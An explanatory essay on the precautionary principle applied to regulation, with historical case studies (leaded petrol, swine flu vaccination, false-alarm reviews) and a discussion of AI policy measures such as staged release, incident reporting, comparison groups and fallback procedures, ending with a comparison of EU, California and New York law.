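A council that compared only "now" with "never" would install the permanent lining and expect to gain £20 million. Waiting is worth £8 million more, because the council can still reject the lining if the tests go badly. The best choice is a lining the council can remove cheaply, which gives the city the early savings and lets it avoid the later loss. Installing a removable lining now is better than waiting as long as removal costs less than about £33 million.

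Waiting is valuable here only because the tests are running. Without them, the council would know no more after ten years than it does today, and installing the lining then would gain £10 million on average, half as much as installing it at once. With the tests, waiting gains £28 million on average, and economists call the extra £18 million the *quasi-option value*. Slow harms pose a serious difficulty because some of the evidence comes only from long use. A council could line a few streets and monitor them for decades, but residents elsewhere would go without the benefits in the meantime.

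### Harm caused by precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the precautionary principle, in its strong form, gives no guidance. Restricting a technology creates risks, and so does allowing it. A rule against taking any unproven risk would forbid both. He argued that people think the principle gives them guidance because they notice some risks and overlook others.

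People harmed by delay can be as hard to identify as those harmed by lead. If a useful medical device arrives five years late, nobody can tell which patients it would have saved. If AI caused the 4.2-percentage-point rise in adenoma detection at the US veterans' hospitals, hospitals that wait for proof that it prevents cancer deaths will miss adenomas that AI would have helped find in about 42 of every 1,000 patients.

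After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan shut down most of its nuclear plants, as the OECD notes. Electricity prices rose, and *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates that people used less energy as a result and that the extra deaths in cold weather outnumbered those from the accident. A fairer comparison would be with the deaths the shutdown prevented by averting future accidents, but those are much harder to estimate. Still, the study shows that a precaution can kill people unconnected with the original hazard.

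A replacement can also do harm. When refiners took lead out of petrol, they used MTBE to restore some of the lost octane. The people who assessed MTBE drew on what they knew about engines, combustion and air pollution. They largely disregarded information that it persists in groundwater and makes water taste and smell unpleasant, and they underestimated leaks from filling stations' storage tanks. They also gave little formal scrutiny to alternatives such as ethanol. Removing lead was still right, since spoiled water is a smaller harm than damage to children's brains, but it was a mistake to examine MTBE much less closely than lead.

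Sunstein's objection defeats a rule that counts only the risks of acting too late. It is weaker against the threshold calculation, which can include the risks of precaution as a cost. Suppose a replacement has a 10% chance of causing harm worth 100. This expected harm of 10 raises the cost of restriction from 10 to 20, so the threshold for restricting the product that will become entrenched rises from 5% to 10%. Sunstein accepted a narrower form of precaution for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

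### How often warnings prove false

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) investigates how common false alarms are. Hansen and Tickner presented the review again in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, part of the agency's 2013 volume. The researchers searched publications and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases that somebody had described as over-regulation or a needless scare.

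A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had taken mandatory action and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% to 95% on the scale used) that the suspected risk did not exist. The evidence came from international scientific reviews where these existed, then from national reviews, and from journal articles if there were neither.

| Finding | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
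| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government had acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The nitrite case shows that officials have options between banning a substance and allowing its unrestricted use. Nitrites in bacon can form cancer-causing chemicals, but they also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no detectable amounts of these cancer-causing chemicals.

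Only two of the four false alarms involved restricting something harmless. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats, apparently through a mechanism that does not operate in people. American regulators were also slow to approve irradiation, which kills bacteria in food. In the other two cases, officials had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 because they expected a crop disease to return in force, and the government tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu in 1976.

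The swine flu programme began after twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a virus similar to the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. One of the soldiers died. A government adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The director of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues reportedly rejected the idea during a coffee break, because distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were falling ill.

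About 40 million Americans received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The pandemic never came. The programme cost about $225 million, including legal claims, while the 1957 flu pandemic had cost $7 billion. If vaccination would have prevented the whole loss from a similar pandemic, the programme was worth its cost as long as the chance of one was above about 3%, ignoring inflation and the harm from the vaccine. Acting early can therefore be reasonable even when the expected harm never comes.

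Critics think the review undercounts false alarms. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count them but objected that the researchers had called many highly uncertain risks "real". For example, they sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, and statistical associations as proven causes. He argued that even a nonexistent risk could count as real by such criteria.

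The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group, complained in an article published by Cambridge Network that the definition leaves out scares that never led to regulation. The article wrongly reported that the review describes the evidence on the MMR vaccine as uncertain. But the complaint has some merit, because fewer British parents had their children vaccinated after the MMR scare, even though the government never restricted the vaccine.

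Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. The 32 uncertain cases matter most, because if every one involved regulation and proved harmless, there would be 36 false alarms instead of four.

Even an accurate count would not show how many false alarms a more cautious policy would produce, because these governments usually demanded a lot of evidence before acting, which keeps false alarms rare. If a government restricted every product with a 10% chance of serious harm, about nine in ten restrictions would be unnecessary. The policy would still be worthwhile if each restriction cost 10 units and preventing the harm from the tenth product saved 200, since ten restrictions would cost 100 in total.

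### The evidence dilemma in AI policy

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks and how to reduce them arrives slowly. Governments may adopt useless or harmful rules if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. Unlike the Collingridge dilemma, this problem would exist even if AI were easy to remove.

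Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn against demanding strong evidence before regulating. They argue that doing so leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They also argue that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay action. They propose 15 goals for regulation that would produce evidence, including registers of AI models, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

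Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) put more weight on evidence as the basis for policy in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*. But they also want governments to help produce that evidence by encouraging tests before release, requiring developers to be more open, monitoring harm after release and protecting outside researchers who look for faults.

The two groups therefore largely agree about gathering information. The threshold calculation supports this, because an incident report costs far less than a ban and so is worth requiring at a much lower probability of harm. The harder disagreement is about whether to restrict AI while the evidence is still coming in. The history of leaded petrol supports Casper and his co-authors on one point, because the US government never carried out the long-term studies its own committee urged in 1926. A policy of waiting for evidence needs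 someone with the money and legal duty to collect it.

### Which delays and costs AI measures can reduce

**Staged release** means giving a system to a small group before everyone else. Suppose a developer gives a model to 10,000 people for a year and then to 10 million. If it injures one user in 1,000 within three months, the developer can stop after about ten injuries instead of about 10,000. If the injury takes five years to appear, all 10 million people will have used the model before it does. Staging can also miss rare harms. A harm that affects one user in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of injuring nobody in the small group.

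A staged release thus limits the committed harm from faults that appear quickly. It helps with slower faults only if researchers keep following the first users, who would show the harm a year before the rest. It also requires the developer to keep control of the model. A developer that publishes a model's parameters cannot recall the copies, so the agency's advice about persistent substances also applies to that model.

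**Incident reporting** shortens the part of the recognition lag when someone knows about a problem but others don't. With a reporting deadline of a few days, the Australian government would have learned sooner about the breach of its Medicare portal, but the deadline would not have helped the company responsible discover the breach.

Reports of near misses would help more, because a scheme that covered only actual damage would not have passed on the warning signs OpenAI's staff saw in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But no scheme works without an event to report, and the hiring system Miranda Bogen imagines, which ranks some applicants slightly lower every time, would never produce one.

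**Comparison groups** that work without AI can reveal gradual harm. Researchers who studied lead had no unexposed children to compare with, and AI could create the same problem if every hospital and employer adopts it. A health service could avoid this by choosing some clinics at random to work without AI for several years. It would need about 3,400 colonoscopies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 25%. Detecting a difference in cancer rates would take many more patients and at least ten years.

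If the software helps, patients in the comparison group miss the benefit, and after a few years of good results it may be hard to justify continuing the comparison. But the group also keeps its doctors in practice at working without AI, so they could do so immediately if the software were removed, and train others. Comparison groups are the only one of these measures that both shortens the recognition lag and makes the software easier to remove.

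**Tested fallback procedures** make it less disruptive to remove a harmful system once someone has found the harm, though they do not help anyone find it. The benefits office described earlier would build up a backlog of 20,800 applications while it spent 26 weeks replacing its lost caseworkers. If former caseworkers practised for a few days a year and could return within six weeks, the backlog would be 4,800. Paying for this practice would cost much less than keeping them all employed.

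Airlines already face a similar problem with autopilots. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged them to let pilots fly manually more often, because constant use of automation could weaken pilots' skills. Practice also tests whether staff could cope without AI. An office can switch its AI off for a day and count the delays, which is better evidence than an untested written procedure.

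### What the law requires in late 2026

Lawmakers have adopted incident reporting more widely than any other measure. The table compares the EU's AI Act with the main California and New York laws on the most capable models. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's will follow in January 2027.

| Measure | EU AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Not required | Not required | Not required |
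| Incident reporting | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | Safety incidents, within 72 hours |
| Comparison groups without AI | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Tested fallback for users | Not required | Not required | Not required |

California shortens the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its definition of an incident mainly covers deaths, injuries and events that raise the risk of a catastrophe, so a slow loss of skill among doctors would not count.

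The EU also has reporting rules for "high-risk" AI, a category that includes many hiring systems and medical devices. It has postponed these rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Providers will then generally have 15 days to report a serious incident. This deadline depends on their having established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. For a slow harm, that could take decades.

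The high-risk rules will also require human supervisors who can override or stop a system. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, similarly requires human supervision of what it calls high-impact AI. Stopping a system is of limited use if the staff cannot do the work themselves. The AI Act mentions backup plans only as one way to make a high-risk system reliable.

Since January 2025, EU financial law has gone further by requiring banks and insurers to prepare and test plans for leaving the technology suppliers that support their critical functions, which can include AI suppliers. But a bank can meet this requirement by planning to switch to another AI supplier, so it does not have to keep staff who can work without AI.

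Organisations that use high-risk AI in the EU will have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That is long enough to investigate a break-in, but too short to find out whether colonoscopy software contributed to a cancer that appeared ten years later.
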